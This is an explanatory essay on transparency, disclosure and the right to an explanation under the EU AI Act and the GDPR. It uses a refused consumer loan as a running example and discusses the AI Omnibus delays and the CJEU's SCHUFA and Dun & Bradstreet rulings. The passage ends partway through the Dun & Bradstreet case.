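# Explainability and transparency in the EU AI Act, and what counts as a good explanation of an algorithm

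## The AI Act, the people it concerns and the words it uses

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to 2030. Most of it resembles product safety law, in that organisations that build or use AI systems must meet requirements that get stricter as the risk increases. But Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions organisations make about them with the help of AI. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gave people rights to information about automated decisions, as *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes. Neither law contains a test for whether an explanation is good.

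### A refused loan and the parties to it

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a consumer loan. The bank feeds her income, payment history and other details into a scoring system it bought from a software company. Her score is below the bank's threshold, and a loan officer who sees little besides the score sends her a refusal.

The software company is the provider. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds and runs its own scoring model.

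The woman is the affected person, and her legal position is less clear. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six primary categories of actor in Article 3, and the people about whom systems produce results are not among them. The phrase "affected persons" appears in Article 3, inside the definition of AI literacy, but is not itself defined. The European Parliament's text, in the copy kept by Digital Policy Alert, included a definition in point 8a that covered "any natural person or group of persons". The final Act left out that definition, including its express mention of groups.

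The deployer can also be a different organisation from the one that makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a credit agency that runs the scoring system and passes the scores to others, who then decide on loans, housing or telephone contracts. The agency is the deployer, and the Commission treats the system as high-risk even though others make the decisions. This is awkward for an applicant who is refused a loan, because the bank that refused her did not run the system.

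### Risk tiers and Annex III

The Act's requirements depend on what a system is for. Recital 26 in the text of the Council of the European Union, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, describes three sets of rules: bans on unacceptable practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency duties for certain systems such as chatbots. A system can fall under both of the last two. A separate chapter covers providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Most other software is subject to little more than a general duty to support the AI literacy of staff.

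The Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in one part of life and then treating them badly in an unrelated part, or out of proportion to what they did. Recital 31 allows lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose. An ordinary credit score, built to predict repayment and used to decide on credit, fits that description, so the Act permits it but classifies it as high-risk.

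A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, where the AI is the product or a safety component of it and the product needs a third-party check. Annex III works by use. The eight areas in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* are:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition;
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
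- education, including admissions, grading and the monitoring of exams;
- employment, from targeted job advertisements to promotion and dismissal;
- essential private and public services, including welfare benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- law enforcement, including estimates of the risk that someone will offend;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes, including systems meant to influence how people vote.

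The refused loan falls under point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or establish their credit score. Point 5(b) excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but the Commission counts a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims as high-risk under point 5(a), because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The Commission also excludes systems that only value collateral from point 5(b). Software that values a house too low can therefore cause a family to be refused a mortgage, just as a credit score can, yet fall outside Annex III.

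As the law firm William Fry explains in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, Article 6(3) also exempts a system in an Annex III area from the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work that a human has already completed. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guidance, *High-risk AI systems*, a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it consists almost entirely of this kind of evaluation.

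### When the rules apply, and why so late

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), generally known as the AI Omnibus, changed the dates on which the AI Act's rules apply. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III would have begun to apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the amended dates, and the AI Omnibus adds transitional dates for older systems.

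| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original bans, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the exceptions in this table |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
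| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The core of the Act will therefore not apply to credit scoring for another year. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its date has to be considered separately.

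Some scoring systems will remain outside the high-risk requirements after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus applies the date of first sale to the whole type and model, so a scoring product that the software company first sold in 2026 could be sold to new banks in 2029 without meeting those requirements, as long as its design stayed the same. The text does not make clear whether retraining the model on fresh data counts as a design change. Public authorities have until 2030 to comply, but private lenders have no such deadline.

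The European Union legislature gave two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general, and a harmonised standard turns them into specifications. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system complies. According to its *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for this work in May 2023, before the Act was final. It amended the request to match the final text in June 2025, fourteen months before the original deadline.

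The appointment of national authorities was also behind schedule. Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, by 2 August 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their single point of contact. Several member states had not yet appointed any authorities.

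Both reasons are real, and both concern the cost and difficulty of compliance. Recital 2 of the AI Omnibus describes a burden "heavier than expected" and states that protection will not be reduced. This is true of the content of the high-risk rules, which the legislature left largely unchanged. It is harder to reconcile with the delay, because people assessed by high-risk systems will go without those rules for another sixteen months under Annex III and twelve under Annex I.

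### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, explanation, justification

Writers on AI often use these words as if they were interchangeable. The loan shows how far they can come apart.

Transparency means that information about a system is available, beginning with the fact that someone uses it. If the software company published its source code, it would be very transparent, but the applicant would still not understand the decision. The code of a machine-learning system mostly describes how to train and run a model. The difference between her and a successful applicant comes from numbers that the model derived from past borrowers, and from how those numbers combine with her own details.

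Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works by inspecting it. A credit scorecard that adds points for each year in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment is interpretable to anyone who can add and subtract. If a bank treats the scorecard as a trade secret, the model is still interpretable but not transparent, because applicants cannot see how it scores them.

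A system is explainable if somebody can work out why it gave a particular result, either by reading the model or by analysing it with separate tools. An explanation is an answer to that question, suited to the person receiving it. A bank may own software that computes how far each input lowered a loan applicant's score, yet leave her without an explanation by sending a letter that mentions only "internal criteria". A printout of model weights might satisfy the bank's risk analyst but be useless to her. An officer who correctly tells her that she was refused the loan because she missed two payments last spring has explained the result, even if the model combines thousands of branching rules that no one could read through.

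To justify a decision is to show that it was right or lawful. "We refused you because of your postcode" may be an accurate and clear explanation, but also an admission of discrimination. The bank could also convince a regulator that its scores predict default well and that lending law allows their use. That would help justify the practice without explaining why this applicant scored low.

The Act's wording mixes several of these ideas. Recital 27 takes its account of transparency from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. In that account, transparency means building and using systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability", and making people aware when they are dealing with an AI system. It also means telling deployers, such as a bank, about the system's capabilities and limitations, and telling affected persons, such as the bank's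 applicants, about their rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* also focuses on deployers, calling for high-risk systems to be transparent so that deployers can understand them and meet their own obligations.

Under the 2019 guidelines, as the research project PANELFIT summarises them, an explanation should be timely and adapted to the expertise of whoever receives it, "layperson, regulator or researcher". Recital 27 of the Act has no such requirement, and a recital does not create duties of its own. Mondaq's *The Legal Implications of Transparency Related to Artificial Intelligence* records that Parliament's text of June 2023 included an account of transparency nearly identical to the recital's in Article 4a, among principles for all AI systems. In the final Act, that account appears only in the recital.

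The Act does not define "explanation". Article 3 has 68 numbered definitions, but none is for explanation, explainability, interpretability or transparency. The AI Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions for sizes of company, but did not define any of these terms. Courts and authorities will have to decide what "explanation" means from the wording and purpose of Article 86.

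### How the right entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to an explanation. It set requirements for the operators of AI systems but, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out, lacked individual rights and remedies for the people those systems affect.

Parliament changed that on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed several new rights in the text, including a right to know that a decision came from a high-risk system, a right to complain and a route to collective redress. The European Disability Forum, however, objected in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* statement, published the same day, that people could demand an explanation only where the system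 was classified as high-risk.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. *Article 68c* (2024) preserves the version that member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024. In that version, the right covered decisions that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. This was narrower than the limit the Forum had objected to, because it left out high-risk products under Annex I. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. By the time the Act was published on 12 July, Article 68c had become Article 86, in a section headed "Remedies". The restriction to Annex III stayed, so the family with the undervalued house cannot use Article 86 to ask how the software arrived at its price.

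## What must be disclosed about an AI system, and to whom

A right to an explanation helps only after a decision. Most of the AI Act's disclosure duties apply earlier, and most of them benefit someone other than the person affected by the decision. When a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, public authorities can obtain the fullest account of the system, the bank receives a shorter one, and the applicant receives a notice.

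| Recipient | What they receive | Who provides it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation and logs | Provider; deployer for the logs it holds | 2 December 2027 |
| The public | Entry in the EU database | Provider; public bodies that deploy a system | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Deployers | Instructions for use, and output they can interpret | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
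| Companies building on a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| People who encounter AI or its output | Notice, mark or label | Provider or deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Workers and people subject to decisions | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |

The dates for high-risk systems in the table are those for Annex III, not the later ones for Annex I products.

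### Authorities and the public database

Article 11 requires the software company to write technical documentation before it sells its scoring system, and to keep it current. Annex IV to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as first adopted, lists the minimum content. The company must set out the system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. It must describe the training data and their origin, and report its tests, including those for potentially discriminatory effects. It must assess which technical measures a deployer needs to interpret the output. The AI Omnibus lets small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies supply all this on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

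The technical documentation comes closer than any other document under the Act to explaining how the system works, but neither the applicant nor the bank has a right to see it. The provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. For some systems, a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, also reads it. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so possibly nobody outside the company will ever read it.

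Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that providers, deployers and authorities can spot risks and monitor how it performs. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the database searched. The provider of a credit-scoring system has to work out which events are relevant, and its log might show that version 4.2 of the model returned a score of 540 on 3 March but omit the income figure behind it.

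Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An applicant who challenges a refusal a year later could find that the logs no longer exist.

The EU database, under Articles 49 and 71, is the only place where an outsider can look up a system. The provider registers itself and the system before sale. The entry gives the trade name, the intended purpose, a concise description of the data the system uses and of its operating logic, and the instructions for use, which the provider writes for banks but anyone will be able to read there. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and operators of critical infrastructure register nationally.

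Public authorities must also register that they use a system. Private companies have no such duty, so the applicant will be able to look up which scoring products exist in the database, but not which one her bank bought.

A provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, still has to register. Under the original Annex VIII, it also had to publish a short summary of why it considered the system exempt. The AI Omnibus deleted that item. The public entry will still state which condition the provider relies on, but the reasoning will stay in a file that only authorities can request. Recital 22 of the AI Omnibus justifies the change as proportionate. But the provider still has to document its reasoning, so the change seems to save little work, and outsiders lose the information they would need to spot a wrong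 classification.

Providers probably have nothing to register until December 2027, although the start date is unclear. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5 of Chapter III. The AI Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3, so on its face the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so they don't apply until December 2027.

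### What the bank receives under Article 13

Article 13 governs what providers owe deployers. The first paragraph of the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. To interpret a score of 540, the bank needs to know whether it measures, for example, the chance of missing a payment or of defaulting altogether, and over what period.

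The paragraph then ties the type and degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include human oversight and monitoring. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a software company could argue that it owes the bank enough transparency to run the system properly, but not enough to explain a refusal to an applicant. Recital 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) counts against this argument because it refers to deployers' obligations under the Regulation as a whole. But a recital cannot extend the article by itself, so a cautious bank would settle the point in its contract with the company.

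The second paragraph requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. The third lists what they must contain:

- (a) the provider's identity and contact details;
- (b) the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations;
- (c) any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment;
- (d) the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output;
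- (e) the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance;
- (f) where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Point (b) matters most here, and the first three of its seven parts are unconditional. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that deployers can expect and what might affect it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company tested its model only on salaried employees, for example, it should warn the bank that scores for freelancers may be less accurate.

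The other four parts are conditional. "Where applicable", the provider must describe the system's technical capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output (iv), and give deployers the information they need to interpret that output and use it appropriately (vii). "When appropriate", it must report how the system performs for particular people or groups (v), and describe the input data or the data sets used to develop the model (vi). An applicant would most want her bank to have read these four parts, but the provider is the first to judge whether they apply.

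### Human oversight and automation bias

The bank needs this information partly because somebody there has to supervise the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

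Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This matters especially when a system makes recommendations for human decisions, as the loan officer's does. But a warning about automation bias doesn't help the officer tell which scores to distrust. The officer also needs information about the score that can be checked against the applicant's file. If the screen showed that a default in 2023 had lowered the score, and the file contained no default, the officer would have a reason to overrule the score.

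In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of writing this psychological concept into law. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and places much less responsibility on deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness.

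The bank controls much of that context. An officer who has four minutes per file and must justify every override in writing will probably follow the score, however well the provider words its warning. Article 26 requires the bank to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias.

### An interpretable model, an explanation tool or a good manual

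If the software company sells a model that nobody can understand, together with an excellent manual, it is debatable whether this satisfies Article 13. There is some support for both readings in the article's wording.

The argument for requiring more than a manual is based on the words "designed and developed" in Article 13(1), which concern the system itself. A separate paragraph covers instructions, and if they were enough, the first paragraph would add little. Article 13(3)(d) also requires the provider to describe the technical measures it has put in place to help deployers interpret the output, which implies that such measures exist. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which of these measures deployers need. Recital 72 goes further than the article and calls for a design that lets deployers understand how the system works.

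However, Article 13(1) requires only that deployers can interpret the output, which is less than understanding the model. If the manual states that 12 in every 100 past borrowers with a score of 540 defaulted within a year, the officer can interpret the score without knowing how the model calculated it. The article's transparency requirement also leaves room for different solutions, because it uses the terms "sufficiently" and "appropriate type and degree".

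The phrase "where applicable" in Article 13(3)(b)(iv) is the strongest textual argument that the article requires only a manual. The phrase would have no purpose if every high-risk system had to be able to explain its output. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account, and a provider could reply that none are available for its system.

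The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Parliament's June 2023 text would have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable, so that deployers could explain decisions to the people affected. The final Act contains no such sentence.

Practical guidance tends to treat instructions for use as the main means of disclosure. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, describes them as the means of making a system's operation transparent to deployers, and lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help providers comply. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, also read Article 13 as concerning the relationship between provider and deployer, and describe instructions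 for use as the familiar tool of product safety law. Neither publication treats an interpretable model as compulsory.

The Act never prescribes a type of model, but a manual may not always be enough, because Article 13(1) requires the provider to make sure deployers can use the system's output appropriately. Appropriate use of a credit score includes deciding when to overrule it. A table of past default rates shows a loan officer how often the system is wrong, but doesn't help the officer decide whether to overrule the score in a particular case. Where oversight depends on the individual case, the provider will probably need either a model the officer can read or a tool that breaks down each result. Good instructions might be enough for a system whose output a deployer can easily check against the facts.

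A tool for explaining a model needs its own instructions, because users can misread its output. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease, along with SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each input a number for its contribution to the result. In one of their examples, a chart of SHAP values for similar patients suggests that the predicted risk rises with age. When they varied only the age of the doctor's patient, the model's prediction fell as age increased. The chart displayed the SHAP values correctly, but the natural way to read it was wrong.

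As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card", which accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions it does and does not support. The provider writes the card, so the doctor does not have to know the mathematics. They argue that such cards could help providers meet Article 13, and that deployers could use them to prepare explanations for affected people. They leave the question of whether the cards reduce misreading to future work.

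### What a standard would settle

In practice, much of this may depend on harmonised standards. In October 2026, Günther and colleagues described the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act as still under development. Providers therefore cannot yet rely on a harmonised transparency standard for legal protection. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains the presumption of conformity under Article 40(1).

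The presumption would apply only to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11 to 14, and only to the extent that the standard covers them. An authority could still find that a system falls short. If the standard accepted a manual without any explanation tool, a provider that supplied only a manual would be in a strong position, even if Article 13(1) is better read as requiring more. The bank's own duties are outside Section 2, so no standard under Article 40(1) would create a presumption that its notice or explanation to the applicant was adequate.

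The Commission also has to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. The AI Omnibus added Article 26, on deployers, to that list. It set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product law, but none for the guidelines on Articles 13 and 26. Under Recital 40 of the Omnibus, support measures should be ready "in due time".

### Companies that build on general-purpose models

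The software company may have little insight into its own product if it built the scoring system on another firm's general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of such models to keep technical documentation for authorities, and to give companies that build on them enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, says that Annexes XI and XII list what this documentation contains. Annex XII covers items such as architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, acceptable uses and the type and origin of the training data, but not why the model gives a particular answer. Most open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, though every provider must publish a summary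 of the training content. Enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The AI Omnibus gives providers of high-risk systems some more leverage over their suppliers. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between them now expressly covers suppliers of models, and it must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs.

### Chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and deepfakes

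Individuals already benefit from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers systems of every risk class, as the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to systems that engage in a genuine, direct, two-way exchange with a person, which excludes systems that run purely in the background. If the applicant asks the bank's chatbot about opening hours, she therefore has to know that a machine is answering, but Article 50 gives her no right to know that another machine is scoring her.

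Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them, whether the analysis happens live or later on a recording. According to the European Commission, the notice need not state what the system is for. A shop could put up a sign saying that it uses emotion recognition without telling customers whether it does so to choose advertisements or to catch thieves.

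Article 50 divides the duty to disclose synthetic content between providers and deployers. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its origin. Source code is exempt, and so are systems that only assist with standard editing. Deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The provider's machine-readable mark does not satisfy this duty, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools. For deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works, deployers need only disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work.

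Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. A spell-check does not count as review. The Act does not apply to someone who posts a deepfake in a purely personal capacity.

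The guidance on these duties is now complete. A code of practice on marking and labelling came out on 10 June 2026. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the European Commission found the code adequate on 8 July and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed this finding the next day. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared in final form on 20 July.

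The code is voluntary and covers marking, deepfakes and public-interest text, but not chatbots or emotion recognition. Signatories commit to marking content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They can use the code to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign must show this by other means, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing brings less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because these codes give no presumption of conformity, according to Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus.

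Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that still leaves its output unmarked risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Content from before August does not have to be marked or labelled retroactively. In August, well before the deadline, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

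### Notice to workers and to people subject to a decision

Two other notices are closer to the case of the refused loan because they go to people the system affects. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Job applicants depend on the second rule because they are not yet workers. Law enforcement follows a separate data protection directive instead.

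Both notices are required from December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require the bank to tell the applicant that a model scored her. It does already require the provider of the bank's chatbot to make sure she knows she is talking to an AI. If a separate credit agency runs the scoring system, the agency is the deployer and must give her the notice, even if she has never heard of it.

Article 26(11) does not specify when the deployer must give the notice, or what it must contain beyond the fact that the system is used. Recital 93 recommends adding the system's purpose, the type of decision and the existence of the right to an explanation. Under the article alone, a bank could comply with one line in its application form: "We use a high-risk AI system to help assess creditworthiness." This line does not name the product, so an applicant could not easily find its entry in the EU database.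 An applicant who did find it would learn what kinds of data the system uses and roughly how it works, but nothing about her own score.

The same line would be just as accurate for an applicant who got the loan. If two missed payments led to a refusal, the notice doesn't indicate this, and the applicant has to ask for the reason under Article 86 or data protection law.

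## The right to an explanation in data protection law

The applicant can already ask her bank for reasons under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. For almost seven years, lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation or only a right to general information. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it gives them a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement.

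### What the articles say

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, which in the refused loan example is the bank. Articles 13, 14 and 15, which the CJEU quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), all require the controller to disclose any automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also tell the person why the processing matters to her and what its "envisaged consequences" are.

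Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Article 15 lets her ask for information at any time, including after a refusal. Under Article 12, the answer must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the bank must normally give it within a month and free of charge.

The duty to describe the logic applies "at least" to the decisions covered by Article 22. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant at least to obtain human intervention, express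 her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health data.

Recital 71 lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" alongside human intervention and the right to challenge the outcome, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. But Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, and a recital creates no duty of its own.

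The word "solely" excludes many decisions. In the loan example, an officer sends the refusal, so the bank could argue that a human decided. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in February 2018, token involvement is not enough, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who sees little besides the score and always follows it would probably not meet that test.

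### The dispute of 2017

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published a paper on the GDPR, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining the reasons and individual circumstances behind a specific decision. A bank, for example, can give the first explanation before it decides anything, but the second only afterwards. They found no right to an explanation of a specific decision in any binding article of the GDPR.

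Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not list an explanation among its safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted one in the article itself, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, which suggests that the legislature left it out on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a controller obtains the data, usually before any decision exists, so the information can only concern the system in general. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged" consequences are ones that have not happened yet. Wachter et al. concluded that Article 15 covers the same general information. They saw this as a weakness in the law and recommended adding an explicit right to an explanation.

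Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, can understand it and use it to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. If the bank tells the applicant only that its model considers income and payment history, she has nothing to contest. They concluded that Articles 13 to 15 contain a right to an explanation, whether or not the GDPR calls it that.

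They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision. If a model always returns the same score for the same inputs, a full account of its logic, together with the applicant's own data, explains her score. Recital 71 is not binding, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and this one supports a generous reading.

The drafting history is strong evidence about Article 22(3) but weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own wording. Selbst and Powles's point about systems and decisions works well for a scorecard, because an applicant who knows the points can calculate her own score, but less well for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. Nobody will give her the full logic of such a model, and a rough summary combined with her own data wouldn't tell her what lowered her score. Much therefore depended on how much detail "meaningful"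 requires, which in turn depends on what the information is for.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

A different problem arises when a bank buys scores from an agency, because each can say the other is responsible. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

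The CJEU rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the term can include calculating a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

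The main reason was a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for the logic, which the lender usually doesn't know. The agency knows the logic, but could refuse to disclose it on the ground that it had made no decision. The judgment lets the applicant ask the agency. The AI Act likewise treats an agency that runs the scoring system as the deployer.

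The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that refuses everyone below 500 clearly relies on it enough. The question is harder when a lender weighs the score against a salary slip and an interview, and only the lender has the records that would show how often the score decided the outcome. The applicant may need the information under Article 15 to show that Article 22 applies, but the agency can refuse to provide it on the ground that Article 22 does not apply.

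SCHUFA also concerned two separate companies, whereas the applicant's bank runs its own scoring software, so there is no gap between scorer and lender. But the reasoning carries over fairly easily, because a score that an officer always follows determines the result just as much when one company does both the scoring and the lending.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Work platforms raise the same questions about dismissal, pay and the allocation of jobs. On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some had lost access to Uber's app because the company suspected them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed these cases, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge. The court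 therefore held that the dismissals were automated decisions and that Uber had to explain them.

The court also applied Article 22 to decisions that individually matter much less than a dismissal, such as which driver is offered a ride and at what fare. Missing one ride costs a driver a few euros, but the system that distributes rides determines the driver's monthly earnings.

The court rejected both companies' trade secrets arguments. It also rejected the argument that drivers abused their right of access by making their requests as part of a collective campaign. This matters for workers, who often need data from many colleagues to see a pattern. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) likewise presents the drivers' requests as a way to defend workers' rights.

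The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after they won. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied with the ruling on dismissals.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

SCHUFA and the Dutch rulings left open what an explanation must contain across the EU. The CJEU settled this in a case about a woman in Austria, whom it calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode, had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

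CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. The company had to provide meaningful information or at least give adequate reasons why it could not.

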